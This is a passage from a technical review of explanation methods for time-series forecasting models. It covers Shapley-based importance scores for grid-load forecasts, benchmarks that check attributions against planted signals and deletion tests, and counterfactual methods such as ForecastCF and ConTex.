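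Suppose the flat line is at 6,400 MW, past load raises the forecast for noon to 7,600 MW, and the covariates lower it to 7,450 MW. The covariates account for 150 of the 1,350 MW of movement, or 11%. If the actual load is 7,400 MW, they also cut the error from 200 MW to 50 MW.

The real covariates improve the forecasts mostly on days when the weather differs sharply from the day before or a holiday is near. This fits the larger fall (36%) in Chronos-2's root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors.

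The study reports the gain in accuracy only for all three covariates together, but the 128 forecasts behind each explanation include some that use all the past load and a single covariate. Comparing these with the actual load would show how much of the gain came from the holiday flag and how much from the weather. Zhao and colleagues' version of the Shapley value would do this systematically, because it measures each input's contribution to accuracy instead of to the forecast.

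### Holidays, heating and rooftop solar

In both models, the holiday flag lowered forecasts for public holidays and raised them for the following working day, with larger effects by day than at night. TabPFN-TS also relied on the flag to lower its forecasts for ordinary Sundays and raise them again on Mondays, whereas Chronos-2 took most of the weekly pattern from past load.

Temperature affected the forecast mainly below 15 °C. The forecast was lower when a day was warmer than the one before and higher when it was colder, as an engineer would expect from electric heating. It also fell almost linearly as sunlight increased relative to the day before. Hertel and colleagues attribute this to rooftop solar panels, which reduce the power that households take from the grid.

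The forecasts were poor on several days close to public holidays. One was 7 January 2025, the first working day after the Christmas break, which ends in Baden-Württemberg with a public holiday on 6 January. The holiday flag raised Chronos-2's forecast for the 7th, but the previous day's low load pulled it down, and the forecast was too low. For 8 January, the model's most recent example was a normal working day, and its forecast was more accurate.

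This explanation helps to trace an error after the event, but it is a poor warning because the same pattern can accompany a good forecast. An operator who saw it at midnight might have raised the forecast. In the explanation for 2 May, the day after another public holiday, the flag also raised the forecast and the previous day also lowered it, yet Hertel and colleagues do not list 2 May among the difficult days.

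Two other difficult days, 4 October and 20 June, were Fridays after a Thursday holiday. The flag was 0 on both, as on any working day, although many people take such Fridays off. Hertel and colleagues suggest adding covariates for long weekends and school holidays. An engineer could have reached the same conclusion from a list of the largest errors, without Shapley values.

### Agreement with domain knowledge

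Hertel and colleagues judge the explanations mainly by whether they match what engineers know about electricity demand. This check can expose a fault, as it did with the plain glucose network, but passing it is weaker evidence because domain knowledge often allows more than one answer. For example, they use rooftop solar in the main text to explain why sunlight lowers the forecast, but in an appendix they link the high summer scores for irradiance to air conditioning on sunny days, which would raise the load. Both effects are plausible, so a score of either sign could have passed.

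Nikoltchovska, who co-led the TransnetBW study, and other colleagues warn that explanations can encourage confirmation bias and create false confidence where domain knowledge is incomplete. They recommend treating explanations as a source of hypotheses that need further testing.

The TransnetBW study did not test faithfulness directly, as Li and colleagues did by deleting the highest-ranked inputs. A simpler check would be to change only tomorrow's temperature, as Zhang and colleagues did with insulin and Ansari and colleagues did with a shop's promotions. In the shop example, Chronos-2 forecast higher sales when given a heavier promotion schedule, and its range of uncertainty widened when given a permanent promotion, which the shop had never run. Such a test shows how the model responds to a complete set of inputs, whereas a Shapley value averages over many incomplete sets.

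The groups also hide detail that an operator might need. The temperature group covers both the history and the next day, so its score does not separate the effect of tomorrow's temperature from that of yesterday's. The scores follow the change between the two days, which suggests that the models compare them. Splitting each covariate into past and future values would test this, but it would make ten groups and require 1,024 runs, or about 40 seconds per explanation for Chronos-2 at the same pace. For TabPFN-TS, the columns for the hour, weekday and month are not among the seven groups, so they have no scores of their own and their influence is included in the scores for other inputs.

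Hertel and colleagues took their weather data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that is not available when an operator makes a forecast. In effect, the models received perfect weather forecasts, so an operator should expect larger errors than those in the table. Real weather forecasts would probably reduce the 27% gain, although not the part that comes from the holiday flag. They could also change the importance scores, because a model that infers relationships from its history may respond less to a covariate that has been unreliable.

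The explanations may still be correct. The study shows that Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS use the covariates and that the covariates improve accuracy, but it does not show that seven scores per hour describe the models' reasoning well enough to call the models transparent. This matters because Hertel and colleagues present transparency as a requirement for critical infrastructure.

### Training a forecaster on incomplete inputs

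Leaving inputs out is informative only if the model still forecasts well without them. Chronos-2 beat the simple baseline with only a week of history, and also without covariates, which is some reassurance. But the TransnetBW study gives no accuracy figures for inputs that lack the most recent days.

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the TransnetBW study, addressed this problem in December 2025 with a forecaster called SHAPformer. During training, they hid each covariate and each day of past load half of the time, arguing that a model without such training could behave arbitrarily when an input is missing. The network hides an input by giving it zero weight in its attention layers, which combine information from different inputs.

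The training reduces accuracy only slightly. On TransnetBW's load in 2019, SHAPformer's root mean square error for forecasts a week ahead was 265.9 MW, compared with 263.1 MW for an ordinary Transformer. SHAPformer took about three and a half hours to train instead of a quarter of an hour, but its explanations were faster to compute. It ran all 8,192 subsets of 13 input groups in 0.6 seconds. For the ordinary Transformer, a version of WindowSHAP took 3.5 seconds and PermutationSHAP, a common method based on background samples, took 484 seconds.

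In the version published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues also tested the explanations on artificial load data, generated from a formula that let them calculate each input's share of importance. SHAPformer's shares differed from the calculated ones by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 5.4 for WindowSHAP and 8.0 for PermutationSHAP. However, the researchers acknowledge that the calculated shares describe the formula, not the trained networks. If the ordinary Transformer had learned to rely on different inputs, a faithful explanation of it should differ from the formula.

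On the real load data, SHAPformer's scores rank past load first, while the scores for the equally accurate Transformer put more emphasis on the hour and the weekday. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues consider both strategies reasonable, so domain knowledge is little help in judging the scores. The two networks were also explained with different methods, so the comparison cannot show whether the networks or the methods caused the difference in scores. SHAPformer also cannot directly help an operator explain an existing forecaster, because it requires training a new one.

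### The same calendar in seven formats

The holiday results for TransnetBW also depend on how the researchers encoded the calendar in the input. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, tested seven calendar formats with four models: Chronos-2, TabPFN-TS-3, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3. Their nine hourly datasets covered energy, road traffic, transport and water use, and included TransnetBW's load. All seven formats contained the same information about the hour, weekday and holidays. One used 32 columns of zeros and ones, while others replaced each hour with the average past value for that hour and type of day.

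On holidays, each model's error was 44% to 83% higher with its worst calendar format than with its best. On other days, it was 5% to 10% higher. With Chronos-2, the 32 columns reduced the error on holidays by only 9% compared with no calendar, while the best format, a pair of averages, reduced it by 45%. The same pair reduced the error on other days by only 2%. A weak response to holidays may therefore reflect the calendar format rather than the model's ability to use the information.

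Kreusel and colleagues explained two of the formats with the method from the TransnetBW study. The calendar accounted for 20% to 34% of the importance on holidays and at most 14% on other days, which supports the view that a yearly average understates the role of covariates when they matter most. These shares also depend on the set-up. The calendar covariate contains averages of past load or traffic, which the researchers left in place when they withheld that history, so it retained some of the withheld information. On the other hand, the forecast stayed at the historical average until at least one block of history was present. In one order out of five, the covariate was added before any of the four blocks and therefore received no importance.

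TimesFM-3 fills gaps with zeros or with values interpolated from neighbouring points. To withhold the history, the researchers therefore had to mark the gaps inside the model so that it would not use a reconstruction of the data they had removed.

An input could score high and still make the forecast worse. On ordinary days, TimesFM-3 gave the calendar more weight than Chronos-2 did, yet its error with the pair of averages was 5% higher than with no calendar. In another case, the scores helped to locate a fault in TiRex-2, which forecast too much traffic in Madrid on a holiday. Its scores showed the weekday and holiday averages pushing the forecast in opposite directions and almost cancelling out. In the other three models, the holiday average had the larger effect and lowered the forecast.

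## Importance scores tested against known answers

Domain knowledge alone cannot show whether a set of importance scores is right, and importance methods often disagree even about a single model. *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2023) starts from this kind of disagreement between methods on the same task.

Researchers check importance scores in two main ways. In a planted-signal test, they build artificial data in which only certain inputs determine the outcome, train a model on it, and check whether those inputs receive the highest scores. In a deletion test, which also works on real data, they withhold the inputs with the highest scores and measure how much the forecast or its accuracy changes.

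Hertel and colleagues tested SHAPformer on artificial load data with a planted signal. The scores for the month rose and fell at the right times but by much less than they should have. This result is hard to interpret because either the network had learned only part of the yearly cycle, or the scores were too small to reflect what it had learned.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this problem by taking the reference answer from the model. They remove one planted component from an artificial input and record how the model's output changes. Because they generated the input, they can remove the component without leaving an unnatural gap. They tested nine popular explanation methods on classifiers this way and found significant limitations.

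### Gradients and the 2020 benchmark

Some importance methods use gradients instead of withholding inputs. The gradient for an input is the rate at which the forecast changes when that input changes very slightly. In the earlier load example, the gradients are 0.5 GW per GW of yesterday's load and −0.2 GW per degree of temperature.

A gradient measures only how the forecast responds to small changes around the actual input. Suppose each degree below 10 °C adds 0.2 GW to the forecast until heaters reach full power at 0 °C, after which further cold adds nothing. At −5 °C the gradient is zero, although the cold has added 2 GW.

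Integrated gradients correct this by moving the input in a straight line from a reference x̄ to its real value x and averaging the gradient on the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × average gradient for input i between x̄ and x

From 10 °C to −5 °C, the gradient is −0.2 GW per degree for ten degrees and zero for the other five, an average of −0.133. Multiplying this average by the change of −15 degrees gives +2 GW, the right answer. Like a Shapley value, this score depends on the reference.

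*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested both methods and eight others on classifiers. Each artificial sample had 50 series and 50 time steps. The researchers filled each one with random values, then marked a known set of cells, usually by adding 1 for one class and subtracting 1 for the other. They trained recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks, and reported results for those that classified more than 95% of samples correctly.

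The scores usually identified the right time steps but not the right series within them. If one series mattered at a given step, nearly all the others scored highly at that step too. In a glucose model, such scores might show that noon mattered but not whether insulin or food was the reason. When the researchers gave the same data to an image network, or rearranged it as one long series, the scores became accurate. This suggests the problem was how the networks handled time and series together, although Ismail and colleagues could not explain the mechanism.

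One proposed repair to importance maps scores time steps first. It masks a whole step, measures how much the map changes, and then masks individual series only at the steps that mattered. With a convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.33 to 0.40 on one dataset and from 0.23 to 0.34 on another. The gain was modest and required far more computation.

The benchmark also provided early evidence that deletion tests can disagree with known answers. In most cases, the methods whose top-ranked cells hurt the model's performance most when removed were the worst at finding the planted cells. Those methods may still have been right about the model, because a network can classify correctly without using every planted cell. But a good result on one test doesn't show that a method will do well on the other.

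### Deletion tests for forecasters

A deletion test on a forecast needs a rule for how much change counts, because a forecast has no label that can change as a classifier's does. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, proposed two measures. One removes the top input, then the top two, and so on up to ten, and averages the resulting changes in the forecast. The other measures the share of inputs that must be removed before the forecast changes by 10%. Both replace the removed inputs with random values from the same series.

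The study compared SHAP with omission, which replaces one input at a time with an average and records the change in the forecast. The table shows results for an LSTM that forecast household electricity use from a week of hourly data, after removing the inputs each method ranked highest. The forecasts are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ranking | Average fall in forecast, top ten inputs (higher is better) | Inputs removed before a 10% change (lower is better) |
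|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.114 | 14.1% |
| Omission, using the series' overall average | 0.086 | 13.0% |
| Omission, using the window's average | 0.069 | 13.2% |
| Random | 0.000 | 52.3% |

SHAP was best on the measure that covers ten inputs, about 1% of the 1,008 cells in the window, and worst of the three real methods on the measure that covers 13%, about 130 cells. It was better at finding the few most influential cells, while omission was slightly better at ranking the larger group. The order of SHAP and omission with the overall average also reversed between the two measures on sales data from Rossmann drugstores. With a forecaster made of decision trees, SHAP scored best on both measures and both datasets.

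The methods outperform random scores by much more than they differ from each other, so the test is better at detecting a useless ranking than at choosing between two good ones.

### PAX-TS and NVExplain

PAX-TS, the method from Kreuzer and colleagues, uses small changes instead of large deletions. It raises or lowers one past value by 1%, 5% or 10%, changes the two values on either side by smaller amounts to keep the curve smooth, and runs the forecaster again. The score is the change in the forecast divided by the size of the change in the input. Users can measure the change in a single forecast value, the forecast's maximum or its trend.

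Small changes keep the input realistic, but they have the same weakness as the gradient. In the heating example, lowering −5 °C by 10% would leave the forecast unchanged, so the cold would get an importance score of zero.

Kreuzer and colleagues applied PAX-TS to six trained forecasters on ten datasets and sorted the 60 resulting importance maps by eye. In 24 maps, nearly all the importance fell on the most recent value, and the forecasters' errors averaged 96% of a naive forecast's. In 12 others, diagonal stripes showed that the forecaster relied on values from the same point in earlier seasons, and errors averaged 42% of the naive forecast's.

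The patterns that Kreuzer and colleagues treat as signs of a forecaster's quality may instead reflect the data. A naive forecast is easier to beat on a seasonal series than on an exchange rate. Comparing forecasters on the same dataset is more informative. On monthly rainfall, the best forecaster's map had stripes 12 months apart, while a much weaker forecaster relied on the last month. They did not test PAX-TS against planted signals or deletions.

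NVExplain, from Li and colleagues, slides the input window forward one step at a time and records how far the forecaster's internal representation moves at each step. It combines these movements into a score for every lag and future step, giving older movements less weight. On the deletion test described earlier, it tied with TimeSHAP on one industrial dataset, with 99% of future steps passing, and led on exchange rates with 89%, against 84% for integrated gradients. On the weather data it took 15 seconds, compared with 133 for TimeSHAP and 259 for integrated gradients.

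The published formula casts doubt on what these results mean. Each lag's score is a running total of non-negative movements, so it never falls from one lag to the next. If the software follows the formula, the lags are ranked in the same order for every input. On the published weather map, the most recent lags rank highest. A fixed rule that recent values matter most would then give the same ranking without using the model, and Li and colleagues did not include such a rule in their comparison. That rule could well pass a deletion test, because replacing the latest values with an average removes the current level of the series from the model's input.

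The method also partly builds in the differences between near and distant future steps. Li and colleagues chose weights that fade more slowly for later steps, so a map in which later steps draw on a longer history does not show that the forecasting model works that way. An optional final stage, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour, lowered the pass rate on exchange rates from 89% to 60%.

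### One player per cell

TempShap, from Zhao and colleagues, is the most thoroughly tested of these methods. It treats each cell of the input window as a separate player in the Shapley calculation, so it can show both whether and when a series mattered. It replaces a withheld cell with the average of that cell's series in the training data, and it uses the negative squared error of the forecast as the payoff.

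The algorithm restores the cells in a random order and then in reverse, so every cell comes once before and once after every other cell. For a 336-cell window, each order takes 337 forecasts. For a linear forecaster, squared error involves interactions between at most two cells, so one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. Other forecasters need more pairs of orders. Zhao and colleagues used 32 pairs for most of their results, but for one Transformer trained on exchange rates, the pattern over time was still uncertain.

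In a planted-signal test of TempShap, the outcome depended on one series only at positions 8 to 11 of a 24-step window, and on another only at positions 16 to 19. TempShap placed the centres of these ranges at 9.7 and 17.0, compared with true values of 9.5 and 17.5. It also ranked both series as more important than the other six.

In a second version of the test, the true centres were 9 and 17. TempShap estimated them at 9.4 and 16.4, and PAX-TS at 9.4 and 15.2. GroupSegment-SHAP, which scores groups of series over stretches of time, gave 13.0 and 11.5. Both are close to 11.5, the middle of the window, which is what evenly spread importance would give. Methods that score a whole series, or a whole stretch of time across all series, could not locate the signals.

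These tests were easier than real forecasting because the artificial values were independent from one time step to the next, so only the planted positions held the relevant information. In a real temperature record, the values at eight and nine o'clock are nearly the same, and a forecaster could use either.

Zhao and colleagues also checked TempShap on real data with DLinear, a linear forecaster whose coefficients give the exact contribution of every cell to a forecast. A version of TempShap that scores the forecast reproduced these contributions almost perfectly on all three datasets. This confirms that the algorithm calculates what it is meant to, but doesn't show whether those values summarize a more complicated network well.

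### Attributing an error instead of a forecast

TempShap scores accuracy, so it can't be used until the actual outcome is known. A grid operator could use it to investigate an error in yesterday's forecast, but not to understand tomorrow's forecast.

For a linear forecaster, Zhao and colleagues' expansion of the squared error leads to a simple link between an input's error score, which is positive if the input reduced the error, and its ordinary forecast score:

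error score = forecast score × (error with all inputs withheld + error with all inputs restored)

Here the error is the actual value minus the forecast. In the earlier load example, the two errors are +1 and −2 GW, which add up to −1 GW, so each error score is the forecast score with its sign reversed.

Within one forecast of this kind, the two sets of scores rank the inputs by size in the same order. They diverge when an analyst averages over many forecasts. Suppose an input raises the forecast by 1 GW every day, which reduces the error on half the days and increases it by the same amount on the other half. Its average forecast score is 1 GW, but its average error score is zero, because the forecaster relies on the input without becoming more accurate overall. Engineers need the error score to decide which sensor to keep and the forecast score to check what the model responds to.

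The choice of payoff matters less if the analyst averages the absolute values of the scores, as Zhao and colleagues did to find out when each series mattered. Switching to the forecast as the payoff moved the average position by at most 0.3 steps and changed the top-ranked series in only one of nine cases.

### Two near-copies of one input

Any method that removes one input at a time works poorly when inputs carry the same information. For example, a forecasting model might use two thermometers on the same roof. On a cold day, each reading adds 2 GW to the forecast, and with both included the forecast equals the actual load.

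| Readings available | Forecast too low by | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 GW | 16 |
| Either one | 2 GW | 4 |
| Both | 0 GW | 0 |

The two thermometers together reduce the squared error by 16. Removing either one from the full input raises the error from 0 to 4, so one-at-a-time removal gives each a score of 4. The scores add up to 8, half the joint reduction.

The Shapley calculation also counts what a thermometer contributes when the other is missing. The one restored first reduces the squared error by 12, from 16 to 4, and the one restored second reduces it by 4, to 0. Each thermometer comes first in half the orders, so each gets the average of 12 and 4, which is 8. Together they get 16, or 100% of the original error.

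Zhao and colleagues found almost the same percentages with a trained network. They gave an LSTM two noisy copies of the signal that determined the outcome, along with six irrelevant series. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, removing one cell at a time credited the pair with 50% of its joint value, and TempShap credited it with 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the figures were 84% and 72%, but they varied too much between runs to distinguish the methods.

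In the thermometer example, credit is missing because the payoff is the squared error. If the payoff were the forecast itself, removing either thermometer would lower it by 2 GW and removing both would lower it by 4 GW, so removing one at a time would give full credit. One-at-a-time removal fails under both payoffs when a forecaster needs only one of the two readings, because removing either changes nothing and both score zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' reference answers have the same weakness because they are computed by removing one component at a time. If a model could use either of two planted components, their benchmark would penalize a method for crediting both.

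Shapley values don't guarantee a result near 100% either. They must add up to the total for all inputs, but the share that goes to a particular pair isn't fixed. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with whole series as players instead of cells, the pair received 347% of its joint value, split unevenly between the copies. They suggest that removing one copy's entire history gives the network a highly unnatural input. As in the TransnetBW study, the choice of groups changed the scores while the model stayed the same.

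Real data contain many such copies. The Jena weather records include both air temperature and potential temperature, which is the temperature adjusted to a standard air pressure. Zhao and colleagues trained three forecasting models to predict air temperature from these records. Potential temperature ranked first in importance for two of the models, and air density ranked first for the third. An analyst who took the top-ranked feature to be the main physical cause would reach different conclusions depending on the model.

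### How the replacement value decides the winner

Zhao and colleagues then ran a deletion test on real data. They ranked the cells using 24 test windows and deleted them from 24 others, 10% at a time, replacing each with its series' average. A ranking scored well if accuracy fell early. They made 27 comparisons, training each of three forecasters three times on each of three datasets.

TempShap's ranking beat PAX-TS's in 24 of the 27 cases and the ranking from one-at-a-time removal in 26. On the Jena data with an LSTM, TempShap scored 1.12 and PAX-TS 0.55. The scores were much closer, at 0.93 and 0.91, on a dataset of electricity-transformer temperatures, where one series dominated.

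Much of TempShap's advantage came from the signs of its scores. With TempShap's ranking, the test first replaces the cells that help accuracy and leaves the harmful ones in place, so partway through, some forecasters did worse than with every cell replaced. When Zhao and colleagues ignored the signs, TempShap beat PAX-TS in only 14 of 27 runs, which is no better than chance.

The test also suited TempShap, because both replace cells with averages and use the resulting squared error to measure the effect. PAX-TS instead measures how strongly a forecast responds to small changes, whether or not the response improves accuracy.

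The advantage disappeared when Zhao and colleagues stopped filling deleted cells with the average and instead estimated each one from the remaining cells, as in the conditional sampling described for electricity demand. With the same rankings and windows, TempShap beat PAX-TS in 3 of 27 runs and beat one-at-a-time removal in 11. The unsigned version of TempShap now had the best median score.

Zhao and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the two tests clearly alter a smooth series in different ways. Replacing one hour of a winter temperature record with the yearly average creates a spike that the forecaster may react to. An estimate from neighbouring hours restores most of the missing value, so deleting one hour does little damage until its neighbours are deleted too. In 22 of 72 checks on the transformer data, these estimates were less accurate than the average. TempShap still did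 poorly with that dataset left out, beating one-at-a-time removal in only 5 of 18 runs.

The 24 wins therefore show that TempShap is good at predicting the damage from one kind of deletion. That could be useful in a plant whose software replaces a failed sensor's readings with an average. The second test, on which TempShap did badly, is the relevant one if the software estimates the missing readings from other sensors. Neither result shows which ranking best describes how the forecaster works on complete data.

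Building the replacement for deleted values into the forecaster removes some of this ambiguity. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, trained a forecaster called IB-Forecast that first subtracts a learned daily or weekly pattern from the input. A gate then selects a small share of the remaining deviations, and the forecaster uses only those. Deleting a value sets it to its usual level for that time of day, both in training and in the deletion test, so the forecaster has been trained on inputs with deleted values.

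IB-Forecast needed only 14% to 20% of the observations to forecast about as accurately as leading black-box models, and its built-in explanations beat gradient-based and deletion-based methods on every dataset tested. Here too, the test used the winning method's own definition of a missing input. The explanations are also incomplete, because unselected values still contribute to the window's average and spread, which the forecaster uses to set the level and scale of the forecast, and can affect which other values the gate selects.

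### Classifiers that recognise the replacement

Research on classifiers has found another way the replacement value can distort a deletion test. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five importance methods on four standard datasets and found that deletion scores could be high for one predicted class and low for another. They suspect that classifiers learn to associate certain replacement values with certain classes. For example, if a machine-fault detector has learned that a flat line means "no fault", replacing parts of a healthy machine's record with zeros will only confirm its prediction, so even a correct importance ranking will get a low score.

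An average over classes can hide this. A method that scores a perfect 1 for one class and 0 for the other averages 0.5, which looks moderately good. Baer and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for the difference between classes, which would reduce this average to 0.

In a follow-up study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) hid a pattern such as a pulse or a wave in random noise and made it stronger or longer in one class than in the other. They evaluated importance scores both against the pattern's known location and by deletion. The scores were better for the stronger or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets when judged by location, but better for the weaker or shorter one in six of eight when judged by deletion. Within each class, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18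 to 0.29, so a good result on one was a poor predictor of a good result on the other.

The planted answers were sometimes an unfair standard. When the pattern was a sudden rise to a higher level, the importance methods seemed to concentrate on the moments of change, whereas the planted answer covered the whole raised stretch. A classifier may need only the edges to recognise such a pattern, so a faithful explanation could score lower for leaving out the middle. In *xaitimesynth*, Baer (2026) has since released software that generates planted-signal tests like these. It makes the tests easier to repeat but does not remove this problem.

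These findings concern classifiers, but something similar could happen with forecasters, which have no classes, when the replacement is an average. Replacing past load with its average barely changes the input on a day of ordinary demand, so even with a perfect ranking, the replacement would appear to do little damage to the forecast. The same replacement changes the input much more on a day of peak demand. Ozyegen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues average their results over their test windows, which could hide this difference between ordinary days and the extreme days that matter most to a grid operator.

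## Finding the smallest input change that moves a forecast

Importance scores show which past values shaped a forecast, but not which changes to those values would have produced a better one. In the earlier load example, the counterfactual search had a single target, 7 GW. A real forecast covers many future steps, so recent methods target a band of values instead.

### A band instead of a label

The user sets a lower bound L and an upper bound U for every future step t. A changed input x′ fully meets the target if

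Lₜ ≤ f(x′)ₜ ≤ Uₜ for every step t in the horizon

A grid operator could cap the evening hours at 7.5 GW, for instance, and leave wide bounds for the rest of the day.

Most research on time-series counterfactuals concerns classifiers, where the goal is to change the predicted label. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveyed these methods and listed forecasting as future work. If a classifier labels heart recordings normal or abnormal, the search ends when the label flips. A forecast has no label to flip, so the user has to decide how different it should be, for example by setting a band it should fall within. That decision largely determines how hard the search is. A narrow band far from the current forecast may be out of reach, while a wide band around it requires no change. A counterfactual can also partly succeed, for example by bringing 20 of 24 hours into the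 band.

### ForecastCF

Wang, Miliou and colleagues proposed one of the first methods for this task, ForecastCF, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (2023). It starts with a copy of the real input and runs the forecaster. It then computes a gradient using only the forecast steps that lie outside the band. The gradient shows how to change each past value to bring those steps closer to the middle of the band. ForecastCF shifts the past values slightly in that direction, runs the forecaster again and repeats. The search stops when every forecast step lies in the band, or after a set number of rounds (100 in the tests).

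The result stays close to the real input only because the search starts there, takes small steps and stops at the edge of the band. The procedure does not penalize distance from the real input.

In the load example, the forecast is 8 GW. Suppose the band runs from 6.5 to 7.5 GW. Plain gradient descent would lower yesterday's load by 0.86 GW and raise the temperature by 0.34 degrees, which is the smallest change that reaches 7.5 GW. ForecastCF uses Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each input. In its standard form, Adam would change both inputs at the same rate, by 0.71 GW and 0.71 degrees, although a degree of temperature has less than half the effect of a gigawatt of load. In a window of hundreds of values, Adam can likewise spread the change over many values that hardly affect the forecast.

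Researchers score counterfactuals on three measures:

- Validity is the share of future steps whose new forecast lies in the band.
- Proximity is the distance between the changed input and the real one (the square root of the summed squared changes), so lower is better.
- Compactness is the share of past steps that stay the same, within a small tolerance.

Wang and colleagues also used a stricter form of validity that counts only the steps before the forecast first misses the band. If a 12-step forecast misses the band only at step 3, its validity is 92%, but the steps before the miss cover only 17% of the horizon.

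Proximity and compactness can conflict. Raising all 100 values of a series by 0.1 gives a Euclidean distance of 1 and a compactness of zero, while raising one value by 2 doubles the distance but leaves 99% of the values unchanged. Neither measure is very useful without validity, because returning the original input would give a perfect score on both.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested ForecastCF with four neural forecasters on six datasets, ranging from cash-machine withdrawals to the blood pressure of 1,035 cardiovascular patients. They compared it with two simple baselines. One retrieved a past series whose actual continuation came close to the band, and the other multiplied the whole input by the desired percentage change. ForecastCF had the highest validity and compactness in all 24 combinations of forecaster and dataset. Its validity ranged from 56% for share prices with one forecaster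 to 100% for cash withdrawals with two others. For blood pressure, it was 89% to 94%, compared with 48% to 67% for retrieval. Generating each counterfactual on banking data took about 1 to 20 seconds, depending on the forecaster.

### ConTex

ForecastCF runs a new search for every input. *ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network once to propose the change directly. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) applies the same train-once idea to classifiers.

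ConTex receives the real series, the current forecast and a short description of the target: its centre, width and slope. One part of the network looks for patterns in the series. Another part turns the target into multipliers and offsets that adjust those patterns, so the same series can lead to different changes for different targets. The network then gives two numbers for each past step. The mask m, between 0 and 1, determines whether to change the value, and the strength s, which can be positive or negative, determines by how much:

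x′ₜ = xₜ + mₜ × sₜ

If the strength is −0.8, the value falls by 0.8 when the mask is 1 and stays the same when the mask is 0.

During training, the forecaster stays fixed. ConTex proposes a change, the forecaster runs on the changed series, and the training algorithm adjusts ConTex to reduce a loss with four parts. Two of them use the forecast's position in the band:

δₜ = (forecast − middle of the band) / half the band's width

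A δ of 0 is the middle of the band, and −1 and +1 are its lower and upper edges. For a band from 6.5 to 7.5 GW, a forecast of 8 GW has a δ of 2.

| Part of the loss | How ConTex calculates it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | average size of δ | 0.2 |
| Validity | smoothed share of future steps with δ beyond −1 or +1 | 1.0 |
| Proximity | average size of the change in the input | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Sparsity | a penalty on masks that are spread out or undecided | 0.02 to 0.4 |

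The sparsity part divides the sum of the mask values by the square root of the sum of their squares. If every changed step has a mask of 1, the result is 1 for one changed step and 2 for four. A second term, the average of m(1 − m), is largest when the mask values are 0.5, so it pushes them towards 0 or 1. Voets and colleagues tuned the last two weights separately for each dataset.

They also present the mask as a new kind of importance score that shows which past steps matter for reaching a particular target. The mask concentrated on recent steps for smooth series and spread further back for noisy ones. They did not check it with planted signals or deletion tests. The weight on sparsity also partly determines how many steps the mask marks.

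### Sixteen comparisons

Voets and colleagues tested ConTex with four forecasters on four datasets: cash withdrawals, electricity use, tourism and a collection of daily series called M4. Each forecaster used a single series without covariates. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations. The retrieval baseline looked for past series whose forecasts fell in the band and returned the one closest to the real input. The shift baseline moved the whole series up or down until its average matched the level of the target.

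| Method | Validity | Unbroken validity | Compactness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTex | 0.910 | 0.820 | 0.637 | 11.6 |
| Retrieval | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.218 | 24.3 |
| Shift | 0.780 | 0.597 | 0.025 | 26.3 |
| ForecastCF | 0.606 | 0.413 | 0.436 | 6.1 |

ConTex had higher validity than ForecastCF in all 16 cases and the best compactness of any method in 14. Its validity was higher than retrieval's in eight cases, lower in five and within one percentage point in three. It reached only 68% with the PatchTST forecaster on cash withdrawals, compared with 92% for retrieval. Its lead over retrieval is clearer on the stricter measure, although smaller than Voets and colleagues report. They give averages of 0.830 for ConTex and 0.677 for retrieval, but their 16 individual results average 0.820 and 0.725.

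ConTex also made larger changes than ForecastCF in every case, about twice as large on average. Voets and colleagues reply that a small change is no advantage if it fails to move the forecast, and that users can adjust the balance. In their own test of the N-HiTS forecaster on cash withdrawals, ConTex normally reached a validity of 97% at a distance of 16.0. Retraining it to favour small changes reduced the distance to 5.9, but also reduced validity to 60% and compactness, the share of values left unchanged, to 7%. ForecastCF reached a validity of 52% and a compactness of 37% at a distance of 4.1. Much of ConTex's advantage in validity therefore comes from making larger changes.

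ForecastCF also did worse than the shift baseline in all 16 cases, the reverse of the 2023 result. A likely reason is that the two studies set their targets differently. Wang and colleagues built each target band around the median of the input. Voets and colleagues used the same bands for a whole dataset, so their bands were often further from the current forecast. The newer shift rule also aims directly at the target's level.

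ConTex generates counterfactuals much faster than ForecastCF once it has been trained. On cash withdrawals with N-HiTS, it took 0.007 seconds per counterfactual, while ForecastCF averaged between 16 and 108 seconds, depending on the target. But ConTex first needed about 51 minutes of training, so it would save time only after roughly 30 to 190 counterfactuals. Control-room operators who want an explanation every few minutes would soon pass that number, but an analyst investigating one bad forecast would not. Retrieval was also fast in the 2023 tests, taking 0.0001 seconds for 50 series.

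### Histories that could not have happened

Both ForecastCF and ConTex can produce a series that the real system never would. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from diabetes. A counterfactual might recommend eating fewer carbohydrates at one moment to prevent high glucose. Eating less would also change later glucose readings, but a method that edits each value separately can leave them unchanged.

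Voets and colleagues acknowledge that ConTex does not enforce plausibility, but argue that its output should be coherent because it learns from real series, takes the surrounding values into account and avoids unnecessary changes. None of their measures tests this. Retrieval has the advantage, not shown in the table, of returning a series that really occurred.

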